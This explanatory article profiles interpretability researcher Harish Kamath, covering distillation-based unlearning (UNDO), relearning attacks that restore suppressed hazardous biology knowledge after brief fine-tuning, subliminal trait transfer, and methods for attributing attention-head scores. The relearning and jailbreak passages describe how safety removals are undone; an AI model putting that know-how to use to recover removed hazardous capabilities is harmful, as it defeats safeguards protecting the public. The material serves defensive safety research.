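# Harish Kamath on tracing attention circuits and making unlearning robust

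## Harish Kamath's career and the two problems as they stood in early 2025

Harish Kamath is an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and interpretability researchers try to explain how the numbers inside the network produce its predictions. Kamath has worked on two problems. One is unlearning, which means removing a skill or a body of knowledge from a trained model, and how to do it so that a little further training does not bring it back. The other is attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word of a text to another, and in particular why it selects one earlier word over the rest.

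The unlearning work came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and offers some of them a further six to twelve months in London. Lee, Foote and colleagues published the results in June 2025 as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, and the paper's MATS entry lists Kamath as one of its five fellows. Alex Turner and Alex Cloud led the team, known as Team Shard. Turner places the project in MATS 7.0, a cohort that fell between the summers of 2024 and 2025, and says the paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kamath's contributions included the first working version of the team's experiments on hazardous knowledge.

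By the end of July 2025 Kamath was at Anthropic. Kamath is listed first on *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which presented a method for explaining attention. HeadVis (2026) continues that work. The public record consists almost entirely of joint papers like these, whose arguments belong to teams of nine and eleven people, and it contains little evidence of where Kamath's own opinions might differ from the group's.

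### How a transformer carries information between words

Large language models are transformers, a type of network built as a stack of layers. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. The two main kinds of layer are multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information already at a position, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Each attention layer contains multiple separate units called attention heads.

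Given the unfinished text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, continues with "Sally". To do this, the model has to carry information from the sixth word to the twelfth.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced what is now the usual way of describing this, which splits each head into two circuits. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") settles where the head attends. It gives a score to every position the head could attend to, and in the simplest kind of attention layer that score is

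score = xᵀ W y

where x is the residual stream at the second "Aunt" (the query side), y is the residual stream at the candidate position (the key side), and W is a matrix of numbers fixed in training. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, so a high score for "Sally" takes weight away from "visiting" and "sad". The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") settles what the head copies. It applies a different matrix to the residual stream at each attended position, multiplies the result by the attention weight, and adds the total to the residual stream at the second "Aunt".

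The attention problem is that a full account of what a head copied doesn't explain why the head attended where it did, because the two circuits use different matrices.

### Features and attribution graphs

The vectors in the residual stream are hard to interpret as they stand. Single neurons are often no better, since a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so smears each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the model's activations that stand for a recognisable concept ("Sally", say, or "the previous word was a title") and are active only occasionally. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Sankaran (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the decomposition it aims at as

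x ≈ c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

with x the activation vector, c a constant, each v the direction of one feature and each z the strength of that feature on this occasion. The dictionary of possible features is very large, but only a few terms of the sum differ from zero for any one x. The part of x that the sum misses is the reconstruction error.

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network, while a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output using a few active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalised both errors in the predicted outputs and having many features active. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

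Replacing a model's MLP layers with such transcoders produces a replacement model made of parts that people can label, but it is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on half of the test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. So to study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues added the missing error back in at every layer. This makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match is no evidence that the copy works the way the original does.

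The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the leftover errors and the candidate outputs. Each edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the team pruned it. The default setting cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduced the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

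To check the graphs, the team suppressed features in the real model and measured the effects on downstream features. These effects correlated at 0.72 with the influence the graphs had predicted. That is decent support for using the graphs as a source of hypotheses, as Ameisen and colleagues did, but not for trusting every edge. They also found that errors in the predicted effects grew as they followed an intervention through more layers.

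### What the March 2025 graphs left out

The edges add up in this way only if every step between one feature and the next is linear, and attention is not. A head's attention weights depend on two positions at once and then pass through softmax, so they can't be divided into a separate contribution from each feature. Ameisen and colleagues got round this by freezing the attention patterns. They ran the model on the prompt, recorded each head's weights, and then treated them as constants. This leaves only the OV circuit, which is linear.

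The drawback was that the graphs left out the QK circuit. The graphs of March 2025 showed which information had passed between tokens but, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "not why the model moved that information". On the Aunt Sally text, the graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to the output "Sally". In effect, it shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the heads attended to that word rather than another.

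Researchers already had an answer for tiny attention-only transformers. These models contain induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Here the current token is "Aunt", so the head attends to the "Sally" that followed the earlier "Aunt". On this sentence, the new method therefore explained less than older methods had in toy models, and Ameisen and colleagues granted that one might call this a regression.

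The missing step is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question than for induction, which is at least familiar. Asked in what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but did not show the interesting step, how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team found by hand three features that seemed to fire on correct answers, and showed through interventions that they mattered, but could only conjecture how attention used them.

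The omission can also make a graph misleading. In another example, the model had to complete the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it acted mainly by shaping where heads attended. If so, its near-absence from the graph results from the method and is little evidence of how the model works.

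How much this matters depends on how often attention is central to a computation, and nobody had a figure for that. Ameisen and colleagues said they had concentrated on cases where frozen attention did little harm, and that in many others it made the graphs "essentially useless", so the case studies published in March 2025 are a favourable sample. Kamath and colleagues later pointed out a second omission. An edge in these graphs sums over every head that might have carried the information, so a reader cannot tell which heads were involved or why they attended where they did.

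The team had reasons for not including the QK circuit from the start. An attention score depends on the query and the key together, so an explanation has to list pairs of features. With around a hundred features active at each position, a single head has about ten thousand feature pairs for each pair of words. Several heads may also perform a function jointly, in which case the circuit of any one head could be misleading on its own.

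### Unlearning and how researchers test it

Unlearning is difficult for a related reason: a model's outputs can change a great deal while most of what produced them stays in place. Developers usually handle dangerous knowledge by training a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past the refusal. Filtering out the dangerous material before training would avoid this, but it would require sorting an enormous amount of text and retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to achieve something similar with only a short extra round of training.

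In the version of unlearning that concerns Kamath's work, the developer assembles a forget set, with examples of the skill to remove, and a retain set, with examples of skills to keep. These sets are much smaller than the original training data and need not come from it. (Privacy research uses "unlearning" more strictly, to mean making a model equivalent to one that never saw particular records.) One simple method, gradient difference, trains the model to do worse on the forget set and better on the retain set at the same time. Another, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction on text like that in the forget set and holds them near their old values on other text.

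A model that fails at a task after unlearning may have lost the skill, or may only have learned to stop showing it. The usual test is a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the model on the kind of data it was meant to forget and measures how fast the skill returns. A model that has lost the skill should take about as long to learn it as one that never had it. Researchers call the ideal comparison an oracle model, which is trained from scratch on data with the unwanted material perfectly filtered out. Oracles are expensive to train, and without one a relearning curve is hard to interpret, because no agreed number of training steps distinguishes a hidden skill from a lost one.

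One more technique belongs here, since the MATS team's proposal depends on it. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers commonly use it to make a cheaper model out of an expensive one. The student doesn't just learn which token the teacher ranks first; it learns the probability the teacher gives to every token. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

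KL = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

where P(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, Q(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that after "Aunt" the teacher gives "Sally" 0.9 and "Mary" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and it falls to zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. It is a measure of outputs alone. Two models can have a divergence of zero on every text anyone tries and still have quite different weights.

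### The 2024 evidence that unlearning was shallow

By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that the standard methods mostly hid knowledge instead of removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) defined unlearning strictly. If a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. To test for this without teaching the answers again, they used facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. Across three unlearning methods, with at most a 5% loss of accuracy on retained material, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original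 model reached after the same retraining.

That percentage isn't adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, but it is still far too high for a method that is supposed to delete knowledge. The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, for which recovery dropped below 35% for two of the three methods, though not for RMU. Knowledge from a late, short round of training may be easier to remove, in which case an unlearning method tested only on such knowledge will look better than it is. The approach also requires separate facts, which matters for the MATS project because a skill such as writing code can't be divided that way.

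Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, reached the same conclusion using a test of hazardous biology knowledge. The original model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly. After RMU it scored 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Brief fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous material raised its score to 61.6%. Ten such examples cannot teach a model biology, so the knowledge must have survived RMU. A second unlearning method held up somewhat better, with the model scoring 52.7% after the same fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly from the RMU model's residual stream, layer by layer, but got no more than 31.8% right, so anyone relying on that inspection would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

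A defender of unlearning could still argue that gradient difference and RMU are crude tools, since neither makes a model behave exactly as an oracle would. A model trained until its outputs were nearly indistinguishable from an oracle's might lose the knowledge permanently. Testing this required an oracle to imitate, so the MATS team trained small ones.

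## From June 2025: using distillation to make unlearning hard to reverse

The MATS team ran its test in two settings, both small enough to make an oracle practical to train. In the language setting, the team wanted to keep English and remove Korean. Lee and colleagues trained a reference model with 100 million parameters, a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2, on about a billion tokens of each language, then trained an oracle of the same design on only the English. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters, and the team wanted to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division. The training data mixed ordinary English text with equations and short word problems, and the oracle got extra English in place of multiplication and division.

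### Matching an oracle's outputs

The team then trained the reference model to match the oracle's output probabilities, including on the unwanted material. On Korean text, it therefore learned to make the same poor predictions as a model never trained on Korean. By the end, the KL divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a second, randomly initialized student on the same outputs, and it also matched the oracle closely.

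The team then ran the relearning attack, fine-tuning each model on forget data for 500 steps. They repeated it at a range of learning rates and scored each model by the run that recovered the most. This is a severe test, since even the arithmetic oracle, which had no training in multiplication before the attack, reached about 50% accuracy. The student that started as the reference model recovered the unwanted skill far faster than the oracle in both settings and at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's pace.

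The control makes this convincing. Both students' outputs differed slightly from the oracle's, and both processed the same Korean text during the copying, but the random student did not relearn quickly. The students differed only in their starting weights, so traces of Korean in the small remaining output differences don't seem to explain the other student's fast relearning.

A natural interpretation of the relearning speeds is that training adjusts a network from its existing state, and overriding the parts that handle Korean takes less adjustment than dismantling them. A little fine-tuning would then remove the override. If so, this answers the defence that blamed unlearning's failures on crude tools, because even a method that made the outputs perfect would have left the skill easy to relearn.

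This may not extend fully to hazardous biology. Korean made up half of the reference model's training data, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny part of any real corpus. A skill that large may be more deeply embedded in the weights than a few thousand dangerous facts would be.

### Distilling into a fresh model

A developer who already had an oracle could release it, so the useful question was whether a randomly initialised student would be as robust if its teacher were an ordinary unlearned model instead. Lee and colleagues used a procedure they called Unlearn-and-Distill. They first suppressed the skill with a standard method, then trained a randomly initialised model of the same architecture to match the suppressed model's outputs on the original training data, without labelling any of it.

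They tried three ways of producing the teacher, which were gradient difference (GradDiff), RMU and Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt). MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on forget data towards giving every token equal probability, while ordinary training on the retain set protects everything else. On the language task, MaxEnt suppressed Korean very well. The loss on Korean text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose from 3.5 to 12.4, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

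Distillation slowed relearning for all three methods in both settings. In some cases the distilled student relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the student resisted relearning clearly better than the unlearned model but much less than the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

The likely cause is the teacher. The original model solved about 87% of addition and subtraction problems and about 87% of multiplication and division problems. Those figures fell to 62% and 6.8% after RMU, and to 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt. A student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so it inherits any multiplication ability the teacher still has, along with any loss in addition.

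Leaks can also be much harder to see than a 6.8% score. In another small experiment, the team removed a model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the model into a student, which easily relearned the ability. Stories with and without trees have a lot in common, and the teacher's probabilities on stories without trees apparently carried enough information for the student to rebuild the ability. English and Korean overlap far less, which makes the language task easier for this method. Hazardous and ordinary biology probably overlap more, as the two kinds of stories do.

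### UNDO: buying part of the robustness

Distilling into a random network means training a model from scratch, which is the expense that unlearning was supposed to avoid. The team's compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, and then uses distillation to repair the damage. The damage follows one formula, applied to every weight:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

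Here α sets how much of the old weight to give up, β sets the scale of the noise, and the noise is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. Take a weight of 0.50, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and a noise value of 0.2:

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.200 + 0.012 = 0.212

At α = 0 the weights don't change. At α = 1 and β = 1 the student is a completely random network, so Unlearn-and-Distill is the extreme case of UNDO.

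In the worked example, the new weight is almost entirely the old one shrunk, so the name "noise" is a little misleading. When Lee and colleagues varied both settings, α had a large effect on how slowly the model relearned, and β had little. Shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. The important factor seems to be damage to the whole network.

After the damage, the team distilled from the undamaged unlearned model until the student had regained at least 95% of its performance on the retain set, or had gone once through the training data. They measured the result on a scale set by two reference points:

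robustness = (P(UNDO) − P(unlearned only)) / (P(filtered) − P(unlearned only))

where P is performance on the forget task after relearning. Suppose that after the attack an unlearned model solves 90% of multiplication problems and a model trained on filtered data solves 50%. An UNDO model that solves 70% then has a robustness of 0.5, halfway between them.

Damaging the model more made the unlearning more robust, but repair took longer. On the language task, this tradeoff was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement. Arithmetic needed α of 0.55 or more. At α = 0.6, repairing the model took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. UNDO at that setting also held up better under long attacks than three other methods. One of them, UNDIAL, also uses distillation but doesn't damage the model first, and its weaker robustness is consistent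 with the oracle-matching result.

The main claim is that UNDO at its strongest matches retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Lee and colleagues kept both figures in the final NeurIPS version. They counted compute in training steps, but a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to make predictions, so the real saving is probably smaller than 20–40%. The labelling figure is more impressive, though the developer still needs the rest of the corpus, unlabelled, for the distillation.

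### The harder test on hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so the team also used a benchmark closer to the real problem, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to biological and cyber weapons but is not itself dangerous. The model was Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters that Google trained on 2 trillion tokens.

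According to the paper's contribution statement, Kamath's first working version of the WMDP experiments shaped how the team later ran them, while Addie Foote carried out the published ones. Early in the development of UNDO, Kamath also implemented and tested noise schedules, which are different ways of spreading the noise over training. The team's limited trials favoured adding the noise all at once, since the student then recovered faster for the same robustness. Kamath also explored distillation that matches the teacher's internal activations, whereas the published method matches only its output probabilities. If a suppressed skill survives inside the teacher, copying the teacher's activations might copy the skill as well, though that is a guess and not a reported result.

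UNDO slowed relearning on both the biology and the cyber questions, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU. It also reduced general ability. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.49 at α = 0.25. Stronger damage lowered it further, to 0.37 at α = 0.35. At α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, the score was 0.25, about the same as random guessing.

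With α held at 0.25, UNDO no longer had a clear lead, as other methods were similarly good at balancing the retention of other knowledge against keeping the unlearned knowledge from returning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to undertraining. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, equivalent to 0.015% of Gemma's original corpus. They did not have that corpus, so they used a mixture of web text, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations. They expect a large developer to get better results.

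That explanation is reasonable, because the small models needed a fifth or more of their training data to recover from α = 0.6, but it is still a prediction. In the WMDP experiment, a mild, low-compute version of UNDO helped somewhat and noticeably reduced general ability. Whether the strong version works on a useful model remains unshown.

### Whether a damaged copy is as safe as a fresh one

A separate finding, subliminal learning, is relevant to the difference between UNDO and a fully random student. In the original experiment, Alex Cloud, who co-led the MATS team, and other colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

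Bruce Lee, the unlearning paper's first author, connects the two results in a late 2025 essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The trait transfers only if the teacher and student started from the same weights. In that case, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher even in ways unrelated to the data. This doesn't happen with different starting weights, which would help explain why a randomly initialised student picks up the visible behaviour but not the hidden skill.

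UNDO's student, however, is a damaged copy of its own teacher rather than a random network. If Lee's account is right, distillation should pull the student partway back towards the teacher's hidden skills while it repairs the visible ones. This is an inference, and the team did not test it separately. Their relearning curves measure the combined effect and improve steadily as α rises, so any pull evidently weakens with damage. At low α, it could be considerable. The WMDP runs look especially susceptible because they used α = 0.25 with β = 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and leaves the proportions between them unchanged.

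The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. If so, it might not arise in the kind of distillation that UNDO uses. Even then, the old weights that survive the damage would still be a problem.

### Two objections: the price, and the alternative of a classifier

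Lee and colleagues posted a summary of the work on the Alignment Forum on 13 June 2025, and critics soon questioned whether UNDO was worth the compute. On the language task, reaching a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining. One might have hoped for near-complete removal at 1%. A developer with enough compute to get half the benefit at 30% perhaps also has enough for full distillation, which is more robust and less risky for an expensive model.

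The team replied that no intermediate option had existed before, and that the exact percentages come from small models and an untuned distillation procedure. Full distillation in these experiments took about as much training as the original pretraining, which surprised both sides, and a better procedure might reduce that several-fold. Many developers distil their large models anyway, and for them unlearning first adds little compute. That last point is strong, but it supports Unlearn-and-Distill more than UNDO. The best argument for UNDO itself may be that a developer could use 10% of the compute to find out whether a full run is likely to succeed. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how UNDO performs at 1%.

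The other, more basic objection was that one could instead use the same few labels to train an explicit classifier and filter the data with that. An RMU model behaves roughly as though it contained a classifier, producing noise if the text looks hazardous and predicting normally if it doesn't. Distilling such a model is then much like filtering the data with that hidden classifier.

One answer is that an ordinary teacher can pass on the unwanted fact even through harmless text. Suppose the fact to remove is that a company has a warehouse in Leeds. A filter deletes every sentence about Leeds but keeps one that says the company has a warehouse in York. An ordinary teacher that knows both facts will give high probability to "Leeds" where the text reads "York", and the student will learn it. A well-unlearned teacher won't do this. The story experiment above shows that this kind of leak does happen,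 and that unlearning doesn't always prevent it.

This argument counts against filtering the data for distillation, but not against filtering the data and then pretraining in the ordinary way, which involves no teacher. Against that option, the team argued that their method gives developers more control. A developer can test an unlearned teacher and redo it with little compute before starting the distillation, whereas the effect of a filter becomes clear only after the full training run. Critics replied that shallow unlearning is itself hard to test, since a model can fail every question about a weapon and still give informative predictions on the relevant pages of its training data. The disagreement depends on whether an RMU model's predictions on harmless text are the same as the original model's, and neither side had run that experiment.

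The appeal to 0.01% labelling is weaker than it looks in this context, since a classifier can learn from a small labelled sample too.

### Keeping the knowledge out, or keeping it in one place

Two months later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, they pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times what the best post-training defences withstood. Filtering caused no measured loss of other abilities.

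On the available evidence, filtering the training data is a better option than UNDO for a developer about to train a new model. It was tested on a model more than three times the size of Gemma-2-2B, and the model's general abilities stayed intact. Filtering can't help with models that already exist. Like every form of removal, it also doesn't prevent a model from using the missing knowledge when the prompt supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

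Filters also miss some hazardous documents and flag harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, develops an earlier technique called gradient routing, which several members of the MATS team had worked on. The developer reserves a small part of the network before training starts. Text labelled as hazardous can change only the reserved part. For text labelled as safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text trains the whole network as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

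What the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text still ends up mostly in the reserved part, because that is where the network already handles the subject. If a filter missed the same text, the whole model would learn from it. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove, restoring normal performance on biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU. Strict filtering also required 92 million, but it removed medicine, chemistry and earth science as well as biology. The masking slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. As with filtering, the developer has to decide what to remove before training begins.

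### Whether cheap removal is possible at all

In the same late-2025 essay, Lee draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the oracle-matching result than the paper did. Lee presents the essay as a personal account, so it isn't evidence of Kamath's view. Lee argues that networks learn weights that help with prediction, and that the same weights support many abilities at once. Really removing an ability therefore means rebuilding a large part of the structure, which should take a correspondingly large amount of compute. Lee thinks damage on UNDO's scale is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, and suspects that for robust unlearning that takes little compute, "the goal itself may be incoherent". Lee is hopeful about distillation and designs like gradient routing.

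This claim goes beyond the experiments, which covered training on outputs and a handful of other methods, and Lee concedes having no formal argument that the pattern must hold. Lee also allows that an interpretable, sparse model might be different, which is hard to reconcile with the claim because it would make the obstacle a limit of present knowledge. If researchers could locate a skill, they could target the damage at it, and several critics of UNDO thought this was the most promising way to reduce the compute it needs. Targeting would probably work better for isolated facts than for something as diffuse as deception.

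In 2026, researchers were still looking for a robust unlearning method that takes little compute. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents MCU, an addition to existing unlearning methods that targets minor components of a model's internal representations. The researchers compared models with and without MCU at nearly equal accuracy on the forget set, so that a better starting point could not explain the result. The models with MCU consistently recovered less after retraining. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model on an edited version of its own predictions, without a retain set, and reports resistance to relearning.

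Both results count somewhat against Lee's pessimism. *SHRED* is the more surprising, because a model that distils from itself without first being damaged resembles the student that failed the oracle-matching test. But recovering less than a rival method is an easier standard to meet than the one the MATS team set. To refute Lee, a method that uses little compute would have to produce a model that relearns the knowledge as slowly as one that never had it.

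## July 2025: explaining why an attention head attends where it does

The March 2025 graphs did not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and an early attempt to fill this gap had limited success. In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described an idea they called QK diagonalization in *Progress on Attention*. They trained one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, then let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same index. If a few of these pairs could reproduce the head's attention pattern, each pair would be a readable reason for the head to attend where it does.

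In the simplest version, where each feature was a single direction, the team struggled to match the patterns closely with only a few features active. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more features didn't help. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that their biggest remaining question was why models attend where they do.

Three months later, Kamath and colleagues took an approach they call "somewhat brute force". They took features that SAEs had already found in the residual stream and listed every pair, instead of training a new tool to find a compact set of reasons.

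### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The method starts from the score xᵀWy and uses an SAE to write both residual-stream vectors, x on the query side and y on the key side, as sums:

x = c + q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … + e

y = c + k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + f

Here the u's and v's are feature directions, the q's and k's are the features' strengths, c is the SAE's constant, and e and f are the reconstruction errors. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in x if y stays fixed and linear in y if x stays fixed. It therefore multiplies out like two brackets in school algebra. The pair made of query feature i and key feature j contributes

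qᵢ × kⱼ × (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

The bracket is a fixed weight for that head and pair of features, while the two strengths depend on the text. In the remaining terms, at least one side is the constant or an error instead of a feature. Kamath and colleagues sort all the terms by size and show each with the descriptions of its features. They call this list a QK attribution.

In this invented example, a head attends from "she" to "chef" in "The chef thanked the waiter because she". The constant and the errors are zero, and strengths are in brackets.

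| Feature at "she" | Feature at "chef" | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pronoun for a person (2) | person (3) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| clause gives a reason (1) | subject of a verb (1) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| clause gives a reason (1) | person (3) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| pronoun for a person (2) | subject of a verb (1) | 0 | 0 |

The score is 3.1, and nearly all of it comes from a pronoun matching a person.

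The terms always add up exactly to the score, but this follows from the algebra and would hold even for a useless set of features. The list is informative only if the features mean something, the error terms are small and a few pairs dominate the thousands of others. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) offers some support for the last condition, reporting that for one attention head the interactions were quite sparse, with one pair much stronger than any other. (A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE.) But *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention can depend on the balance between many positive and negative interactions. In that case the largest few terms could be a poor summary.

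Many models rescale the residual stream before computing attention scores, so the feature directions must first pass through a linear approximation of that normalisation step. Many also use rotary position encoding, which changes the matrix W depending on the two words' positions, so the score reflects positional information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for plain attention and expect the basic idea to extend to all the common variants.

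### Why explaining the score doesn't fully explain the attention

Softmax makes the words compete. Suppose that in the same sentence "waiter" has a score of 2.1. If these were the only two candidates, "chef" would get

e^3.1 / (e^3.1 + e^2.1) ≈ 0.73

or 73% of the attention. Had "waiter" scored 4.1, "chef" would have got only 27%, although every number in the table would be the same.

The ranking can also put the wrong reason first. A waiter is a person too, so "waiter" probably gets the same 3.0 from the pronoun and the same −0.3 from the clause. If the only other contribution to its score is −0.6 from an "object of a verb" feature, the shared contributions cancel, and the difference between the two words comes from the 0.4 that "chef" gets for being a subject and the 0.6 that "waiter" loses for being an object. The top line of the table therefore explains why the head attends to people,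 but not why it attends to "chef" more than "waiter".

At least in plain attention without normalisation, a term that pairs a query feature with the constant c doesn't affect where the head attends, however large the term is. It adds the same amount to the score at every key position, so softmax cancels it.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their method produces a list for every position, including the negative contributions, so a researcher can compare the candidates by hand, but the team had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects. This was still true in May 2026, when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) noted in *HeadVis* that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher. They had studied only one pair of tokens at a time, so such logic "would be invisible to us". Subtracting one word's list from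 another's, as in the chef example, would help where there are two obvious candidates, but a long document has thousands of candidates.

### Finding which heads carried the information

An explanation of a head's score is useful only if that head mattered to the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much of an edge each head carried, which they call the head loading. In their new graphs, an edge from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next has an MLP part, a part that the residual stream carries over directly, and an attention part. The attention part is a sum over heads, and the share of head h is

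a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The factors a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, and v_s and v_t are the features' directions. V_h and O_h are the two matrices of the head's OV circuit, so the bracket measures how strongly the head writes the target feature when it copies the source feature. The last factor is the attention weight (after softmax) between the source position p_s and the target position p_t.

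Suppose that a_s is 2 and a_t is 1. A head with a bracket of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.73 has a loading of 0.73. Another head might give the same word 95% of its attention but contribute almost nothing to this edge, because with a bracket of 0.02 its loading is about 0.04.

A researcher can then start from an interesting edge, find the heads with the highest loadings, and read the QK attributions of those heads at the two positions. Both steps are necessary because, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions* observes, the features that matter most to what a head writes may not be the ones that determine where it attends.

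### Why every path had to pass through a single head

The loading formula works only between adjacent layers. In the March 2025 graphs, an edge could connect features many layers apart, and at every layer in between the information could pass through any of the heads or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, that makes 13 options at each one. Two layers give 169 paths and ten give about 138 billion, before counting the different words a path could pass through. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this. Kamath and colleagues thought a search algorithm might find the important paths, but they left that for later. Instead, they added features to the graph at each layer so that no edge could pass through more than one head in succession.

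They tried three kinds of feature for this. Multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues had introduced in April, imitate an attention layer. Each feature activates at one word and moves to others along its own fixed blend of the heads' attention patterns. The blending seems to be important, because when Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that heads often perform a function together.

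Another option was to train SAEs on the output of each attention layer and add their features to the transcoder graph. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that most such features were interpretable in models of up to two billion parameters. They had also divided each feature's activation among the heads and source words that produced it, while treating the attention patterns as fixed.

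The team chose the third option, SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. With the other two, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. SAEs trained on the residual stream instead reconstruct the whole stream separately at each layer.

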